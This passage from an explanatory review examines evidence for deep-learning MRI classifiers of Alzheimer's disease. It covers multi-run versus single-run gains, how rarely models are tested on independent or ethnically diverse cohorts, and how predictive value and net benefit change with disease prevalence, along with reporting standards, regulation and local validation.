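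The researchers measured performance with the macro-F1 score, which here is the average of the F1 score for people with AD and the F1 score for people without it, including those with MCI. Averaged across the three test cohorts, the method scored 5.0 points higher than the strongest competing method, but that figure comes from a single training run. The researchers also trained both methods five times from different random starting points, with the following results.

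| Test cohort | New method, one run | Strongest competitor, one run | Gain, one run | Average gain, five runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | 0.765 | 0.751 | 1.4 points | 0.3 (−3.9 to 5.0) |
| ADNI | 0.721 | 0.701 | 2.0 points | 1.7 (−0.3 to 3.8) |
| AIBL | 0.748 | 0.633 | 11.5 points | 4.6 (−0.9 to 10.0) |

Over five runs, the gain averaged 2.2 points, compared with 5.0 in the original run, and was not significant in any cohort. Most of the 5.0-point gain came from AIBL, which had only 79 people with AD. The original run scored unusually high on AIBL, at 0.748, while the other four averaged about 0.66.

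The gain over a 3D U-Net, an ordinary network of the same design, is better supported. It averaged 5.3 points over five runs and was significant in ADNI and OASIS-3. Some of it may still come from a change in the effective cut-off. In the single run, the new method had lower sensitivity than the U-Net in all three cohorts and much higher specificity. In ADNI, its sensitivity was 65%, compared with 66% for the U-Net, and its specificity was 84%, compared with 64%. A stricter cut-off would also have raised the U-Net's specificity and lowered its sensitivity. The paper does not report AUCs, which would show how much better the new method ranks patients above other people.

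The benefit also depended on the source cohort. When the researchers trained on ADNI instead of NACC, the method still did better than the U-Net, but it scored only 0.52 in AIBL and 0.60 in NACC. When they trained on AIBL, it did slightly worse than the U-Net in all three of the other cohorts.

Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, alter the network's internal features rather than the scans. They extend MixStyle, a method based on the idea that the mean and standard deviation of a feature across an image reflect its style, such as its contrast, more than its content. For each feature, MixStyle subtracts the scan's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation, which leaves a standardised value z. It then restores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that are mixtures of this scan's values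 and another's:

new value = σ × z + μ

Extended MixStyle adds a term based on skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. With γ for the mixed skewness of the two scans, the new value becomes:

new value = σ × z + μ + 0.3 × γ × σ × z³

If z is 2, σ is 1, μ is 5 and γ is 0.5, MixStyle gives 7 and the extended version gives 8.2. The added term may not imitate differences in skewness between cohorts, which is the researchers' explanation for why it works. If the values of z are spread symmetrically around zero, z³ stretches both ends of the distribution equally and doesn't skew it. Any benefit might then come just from the extra variation during training.

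There seems to be a benefit over the U-Net in telling CN, MCI and AD apart. The published gain of 2.4 points is an average of three training runs, and ten runs gave an average gain of 3.8 points.

| Test cohort | U-Net | Extended MixStyle | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.487 | 0.513 | 2.7 points (0.5 to 4.9) |
| AIBL | 0.557 | 0.609 | 5.2 points (1.2 to 9.3) |
| OASIS-3 | 0.505 | 0.539 | 3.4 points (0.4 to 6.3) |

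After correction for multiple comparisons, the gains in ADNI and AIBL remained significant, but the gain in OASIS-3 did not. The intervals reflect random variation in who took part in the test. Random variation in training adds little uncertainty, with a standard error of only 0.7 to 1 point for each difference over ten runs. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the morphological method's lead over its strongest competitor, although the researchers did not test whether Extended MixStyle significantly outperforms its own competitors.

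The two papers together raise doubts about how far such gains carry over to other tasks. In the 2026 paper, none of the 11 competing methods matched the plain U-Net's average over the three test cohorts. In the 2025 paper, where the task was to separate AD from everything else, Extended MixStyle was one of the competing methods and averaged about 4 points below the U-Net in a single run. Both papers came from the same team and used the same training and test cohorts. A method that helps with three diagnoses may therefore reduce performance with two, so a hospital would need to compare it with an ordinary network on its intended task.

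### Few tests on different populations

Batool and colleagues chose none of their test cohorts for ethnicity. ADNI and OASIS-3 are North American and AIBL is Australian, so the results mainly concern differences in scanners, recruitment and diagnosis. The 83 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed likewise seldom tested robustness across populations.

A count of the entries in their table of 31 brain-imaging studies shows that 15 tested a model on a separate cohort. The rest stayed within one dataset, moved between phases or field strengths of ADNI, or evaluated two datasets separately. Only three of the 15 are listed with an East Asian target cohort. Wang, Li and colleagues tested a model in J-ADNI without adaptation, and the other two studies adapted models from ADNI to a private Chinese dataset called Tongji. The table lists no target cohort from Latin America, Africa or South Asia.

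The two Tongji studies report improvements of 20 and 22 percentage points, the largest in the table. Gains that large require a very poor starting point, as the Penn network's results showed, so they are not enough to show that adaptation helps most when the population changes. The review's tables are also inconsistent about whether one of the two studies used diagnoses from the target cohort. Huang and colleagues caution against ranking methods by such figures, because each study measures its gain against a different baseline.

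They also found that many studies don't report whether any person's scans appeared in both the training and test sets, or whether preprocessing was limited to the training data. One person searched for and selected the studies, so the review may have missed some, though probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

Researchers could use existing HABS-HD data to test how well these methods handle a change of population, because the study's Mexican American and white participants were scanned on the same scanner models. They could train one classifier on ADNI, apply ComBat, instance weighting, fine-tuning and adversarial alignment separately, and compare each result with the unadapted classifier and with using a separate cut-off for each group. If they adjusted every method using the same 50 diagnosed Mexican American participants and tested it on different participants, they could see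 whether any method does better than moving the cut-off.

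## From one successful test to a claim of use at scale

A hospital that tests a classifier on its own patients learns whether it works there. A developer who says the classifier is ready for use at scale is claiming that its errors will be acceptable at untested sites, in populations unlike ADNI's, at whatever rate of disease those sites have, and for years after release. A successful test in another country supports only part of that claim, as the Beijing test of an ADNI-trained classifier shows.

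| Part of the claim | Evidence from the Beijing test |
|---|---|
| New sites | One hospital with one scanner |
| New populations | Han Chinese volunteers over 50 |
| Local rate of disease | One mix of scans, 26% of them from people with AD |
| Stability over time | None, since the study followed the patients' health but not the classifier's accuracy |
| Acceptable errors | Sensitivity and specificity, but not the harm that each kind of error causes |

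### How much results vary between sites

Estimating how much a classifier's performance varies between sites requires testing it at several new sites. Lu and colleagues tested theirs on five cohorts and found AUCs of 0.963 to 0.994 in the four Western cohorts and 0.913 in the Beijing cohort.

A prediction interval uses the average and spread of results from several cohorts to estimate where the next result should fall. A rough 95% interval calculated from the four Western results runs from 0.925 to 1, and the Beijing result fell just below it. With Beijing included, the interval for a sixth cohort runs from about 0.87 to 1. Even this interval is probably too optimistic, because all five cohorts came from research studies, and ordinary hospitals are likely to differ more from one another.

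Performance can also change over time at a single hospital. A new scanner may suddenly shift everyone's scores. Treatment may matter too, now that American regulators have approved lecanemab and donanemab for people with MCI or mild dementia who have amyloid in the brain. If these drugs delay dementia, a model trained on untreated ADNI participants to predict conversion from MCI to dementia will overestimate the risk in treated patients. Endrizzi, Ragni and colleagues (2026), in *The landscape of artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 1,186 studies and found that fewer than 5% included drug treatments in their predictive models.

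### The same classifier where fewer people have the disease

At the cut-off chosen in Beijing, the classifier had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 85.6%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged scans that came from people with AD, was about 70%. As in the earlier example of MCI conversion, PPV falls when fewer of the people tested have the disease. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people.

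| Share with AD | Patients flagged | Patients missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 248 | 12 | 107 | 70% |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 130 | 42% |
| 5% | 48 | 2 | 137 | 26% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of AD after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The classifier's sensitivity (0.952) divided by its false-positive rate (0.144) is 6.6. If 10% of people have AD, the odds before the scan are 1 to 9. A positive result raises them to 6.6 to 9, a probability of 42%. To keep the PPV at 70% where only 5% have AD, the classifier would need a specificity of about 98% at the same sensitivity.

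The Beijing estimate of specificity is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.5 to 89.1%. Over that range, the PPV at a 5% rate of disease runs from 21 to 31%. These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the rate of disease changes. Both often change, because a community where few people have AD will probably also have milder cases than a specialist hospital.

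### When false alarms are acceptable

Whether a PPV of 42% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Decision-curve analysis makes this explicit by calculating a net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / people tested − w × false positives / people tested

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of finding one patient. Suppose 10% of people have AD and the next step after a positive scan is a blood test. A hospital might accept nine unnecessary blood tests to find one patient, so w is 1/9. If the classifier correctly flags 9.5% of all people scanned and falsely flags 13.0%, its net benefit is 0.095 − 0.130/9, or 0.081. Giving everyone the blood test without a scan would have a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/9, which is zero, so the classifier is useful.

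If a positive scan led straight to a risky treatment, one false alarm might do as much harm as finding one patient does good. With w at 1, the net benefit is 0.095 − 0.130, or about −0.03, so treating nobody would be better. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 10 and 40% of patients who receive the new Alzheimer's drugs develop abnormalities on brain scans, with potentially fatal consequences. But doctors would normally confirm amyloid before prescribing these drugs, so the classifier would realistically help decide who gets the confirmatory test.

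### Doubtful cases

The specificity of 85.6% was measured in healthy people with no memory complaints, but doctors mostly scan people whose memory worries them or their families. The same Beijing study suggests how much this matters. Among participants with follow-up, the classifier flagged 66% of those who had MCI at their first visit and 27% of those who were healthy or had only subjective cognitive decline.

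A hypothetical memory clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have AD, 400 have MCI and 400 have subjective decline. If the 800 without dementia had the same false-alarm rate as the healthy controls, the classifier would flag 115 of them, and its PPV for AD would be 62%. At the rates observed in Beijing, it would flag about 373 of the 800, and the PPV would be 34%. The true PPV might be lower still, because the 27% false-alarm rate includes healthy people, who probably had fewer false alarms than people with subjective decline.

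Some people with MCI whom the classifier flags have early Alzheimer's disease, so a doctor might not regard all of those results as mistakes. But detecting early Alzheimer's in people with MCI is a different use of the software, and its accuracy for that use needs to be measured separately.

Clinics also see patients with other dementias or several brain diseases at once, whom the Beijing comparison left out. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) points out that doctors combine test results, medical history and the course of symptoms over time. Most models learn to sort patients into fixed categories using data from a single point in time, so a high score may be a poor guide to how well they would perform in the cases where a doctor would want help.

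### Patients whose brains look healthy

Sensitivity can be misleading too, because some people with AD have little visible atrophy. *How Well Can AI-Based CAD Models Identify Alzheimer's Disease?*, a 2026 news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of such patients by Kun Zhao and colleagues. They used 3,258 MRI scans from seven datasets (1,391 from people with AD, 1,662 from healthy controls and 205 from people with other neurodegenerative diseases). They trained several types of classifier and looked for patients whom the different models consistently misclassified as healthy.

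These 223 patients made up 16% of everyone with AD. They had minimal atrophy and scored better on the MMSE than the patients the models detected, but their levels of amyloid and tau were comparable. In some cases their cognitive scores and grey matter volumes were better than those of people with MCI and even some healthy controls. Zhao concludes that a negative result from an MRI classifier does not rule out AD, and that people with worrying symptoms and an unremarkable MRI may need a spinal fluid test or PET.

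Missing 16% of patients with AD limits a classifier's sensitivity to 84%. If a classifier with this sensitivity and the Beijing specificity were used in a specialist clinic where half the people referred have AD, about one in six of those with a negative result would have the disease. In the Beijing test, 98% of negative results were correct, but the patients there had more advanced dementia, and only 26% of the scans came from people with AD.

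Zhao interprets the missed group as resilient, meaning something protects their brains from the effects of amyloid and tau. But they may instead be at an earlier stage of the disease. *Vision and convolutional transformers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* notes that amyloid tends to level off early in the illness, so people at quite different stages can have similar amyloid levels. Similar tau levels are harder to explain this way. Following the patients would help to settle the question, since atrophy should develop at the usual pace if they are at an earlier stage and more slowly if they are resilient.

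Either explanation is a problem for a screening programme. The new drugs are for people with mild disease, and a programme that sent only those with abnormal MRI scores for an amyloid test would exclude many of the people eligible for treatment.

Ilya Nasrallah, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania who wrote a commentary on the study, thinks researchers probably need much larger datasets because AD changes the brain's shape in varied ways. Larger datasets would help if the missed patients' scans contain subtle signs that current models overlook, but not if the scans contain no such signs. Nasrallah also observes that the models did worse on data unlike their training data, and that different models make similar errors, which suggests that they rely on similar features.

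The share of missed patients could also differ between ethnic groups, since Mexican Americans with MCI in the Texas study had less atrophy than white participants with MCI.

### How rarely researchers test on independent data

Most published classifiers have had no external test. Lu and colleagues cite three systematic reviews in which 2 of 81, 0 of 16 and 6 of 114 studies used an independent validation dataset. The largest review is *Deep learning to detect Alzheimer's disease from neuroimaging*.

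The count of zero independent tests among the 16 studies in *Deep Learning in Alzheimer's Disease* (Jo, Nho and Saykin, 2019) should be at least one. Jo and colleagues included only studies that used ADNI, and they describe one model trained on ADNI's first phase that was right for 91% of people in ADNI's second phase and 93% in MIRIAD, an independent British cohort. This correction makes little difference to the overall picture, and Jo and colleagues call for replication on entirely independent data.

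Newer reviews vary widely in how many studies they cover. Menezes and colleagues review 278 studies, published between 2016 and early 2026, that used scans, spinal fluid, cognitive tests and other data. Young and colleagues review 44 deep-learning studies, mostly from 2020 to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic and Prognostic Prediction in Cognitive and Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Mdluli, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies, and *Stage-stratified benefits of AI-radiomics PET in early Alzheimer’s disease* covers nine that used PET.

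| Review | Studies | Tested on independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Three older reviews cited by Lu and colleagues | 81, 16 and 114 | 2, 0 and 6 |
| Menezes and colleagues | 278 | about 4% |
| Young and colleagues | 44 | 7 (16%) |
| *Stage-stratified benefits of AI-radiomics PET* | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Mdluli and colleagues | 20 | 7 (35%) |

The higher percentages come from the smaller reviews, which had narrower selection criteria, so 4% is probably closer to normal practice. *Artificial intelligence for diagnostic and prognostic neuroimaging in dementia* (Borchert, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) provides a check on this estimate. Of the 255 studies it reviewed, 233 used a single dataset, so at most 22 (9%) could have trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, and some of those may have merged their datasets instead. ADNI was the source for 71% of the studies, and no other dataset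 appeared more than five times.

Without an external test, mistakes in the original evaluation can go unnoticed. A common mistake is to divide slices of each brain scan at random between training and testing. Slices of the same brain then end up in both sets, and the network can score well by matching them instead of detecting Alzheimer's. Young and colleagues found accuracies of 66 to 90% in studies that clearly kept each person in one set, and 95 to 99% in those at high risk of this leakage between sets.

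These studies also differed in their tasks and data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. More convincing evidence comes from a comparison within one study, where accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the researchers validated the model properly. According to Young and colleagues' figures, none of the six high-risk studies ran an external test, which might have exposed the problem.

The review reports that high-risk methods became much less common, falling from 66.7% of studies in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. But the earlier period included only three studies, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Even among the 27 studies with sound data splits, only five included independent testing.

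Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues tested openly available models on OASIS and kept the other computational factors the same. Differences in software are therefore unlikely to explain the drop in performance they found, although differences in scanners, case mix or diagnostic rules still could.

Tests on a different ethnic group are rarer than these counts suggest, because an ADNI model tested on Australian or British volunteers counts as externally validated. Endrizzi and colleagues conclude that external validation in this field does not use geographically and demographically diverse data. Of the 20 studies Mdluli and colleagues reviewed, only two analysed subgroups or fairness, only one used decision-curve analysis, and none formally assessed calibration or tested prospectively whether patients did better when doctors used the software.

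### Reporting standards and regulation

Several recent standards address these omissions. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, including calibration and performance in important subgroups. PROBAST+AI is a companion tool for judging a study's risk of bias and whether its participants resemble the population the reader is interested in. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, people who create health datasets should document who is in them and who is missing, and people who use the datasets should check how this affects different groups.

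Using criteria based on PROBAST+AI, Mdluli and colleagues judged 19 of the 20 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias and one to be at unclear risk. A high risk of bias means that a model's published accuracy is unreliable, not that the model fails. Complete reporting would let a hospital in Mumbai or Lima see whether the developers tested the model on patients like its own, though it wouldn't make the model accurate.

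*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* adds that the scope of a clinical claim should match the strength of its validation. By that rule, Lu and colleagues would need tests in more populations and at more hospitals to justify the term "population-robust" in their abstract.

The law is also starting to require representative data. Under the European Union's AI Act, the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the systems will be used. Developers must also account for the geographical setting. A company selling an ADNI-trained classifier across Europe might therefore have to show that ADNI's highly educated North American volunteers represent patients in, say, rural Greece. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027, though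 the European Commission has since proposed a later date.

American rules deal more directly with changes after release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan specifies which changes the manufacturer may make later and how it will test them, so the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new application for each one. A manufacturer could, for example, use a plan to recalibrate a classifier for new scanners, but a particular hospital may not have the diagnoses needed for the recalibration.

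### General or local validation

Researchers disagree about how much evidence should come before release and how much should come from each hospital afterwards. Menezes and colleagues call for rigorous external validation and more representative data. Mdluli and colleagues want developers to use representative populations from several centres, keep test cohorts independent, and then study the software prospectively in the clinics that will use it. Hospitals that adopt an untested model expose their patients to its errors while they find out whether it works, and many have no staff who could test it.

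Others doubt that any amount of testing elsewhere can show that a model will work at a new site. In 2023, Ben Van Calster and colleagues argued in BMC Medicine that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model, because performance varies between places and over time. The same year, Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed in Nature Medicine that repeated local validation should replace external validation. On this view, a hospital in Seoul learns little from a good result in Beijing and should test the model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards.

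The evidence from ADNI-trained classifiers supports the local view on cut-offs and probabilities. In Beijing, the classifier overestimated risk on average but still ranked patients well. The brightness of the Argentine PET scans caused large losses in performance that a test at another hospital would not have revealed. Anyone who installed either classifier without checking local results could have made many avoidable mistakes.

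Local validation needs more patients than many hospitals have. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 138 people with confirmed Alzheimer's disease. If 10% of the people it scans have the disease, it must scan and diagnose almost 1,400. Separate estimates for two ethnic groups would need 138 people with the disease from each. A small hospital therefore has to rely on sensitivity estimates from tests elsewhere, and those tests are more informative if they include many sites and populations.

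Some checks need far fewer people. About 100 diagnosed patients and controls would probably be enough to detect a calibration shift as large as the one estimated for Beijing. A hospital could use a sample that size to catch gross failures and adjust the probabilities, and rely on external studies for the errors it can't measure precisely. This seems more practical than either extreme, but it depends on developers publishing results separately for each site and group, so that a hospital can find those most like its own.

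After installing the classifier, a hospital can monitor the share of people it flags without waiting for diagnoses. If the hospital scans 100 people a month and 10% have AD, the classifier would flag about 22 of the 100 at the Beijing error rates, though chance would usually put the count anywhere from 14 to 31. If the monthly count rose to 40 after a scanner upgrade, the hospital would have reason to stop using the results until doctors had checked a sample. A normal count would not rule out a problem, because the classifier could be missing more patients while raising more false alarms.
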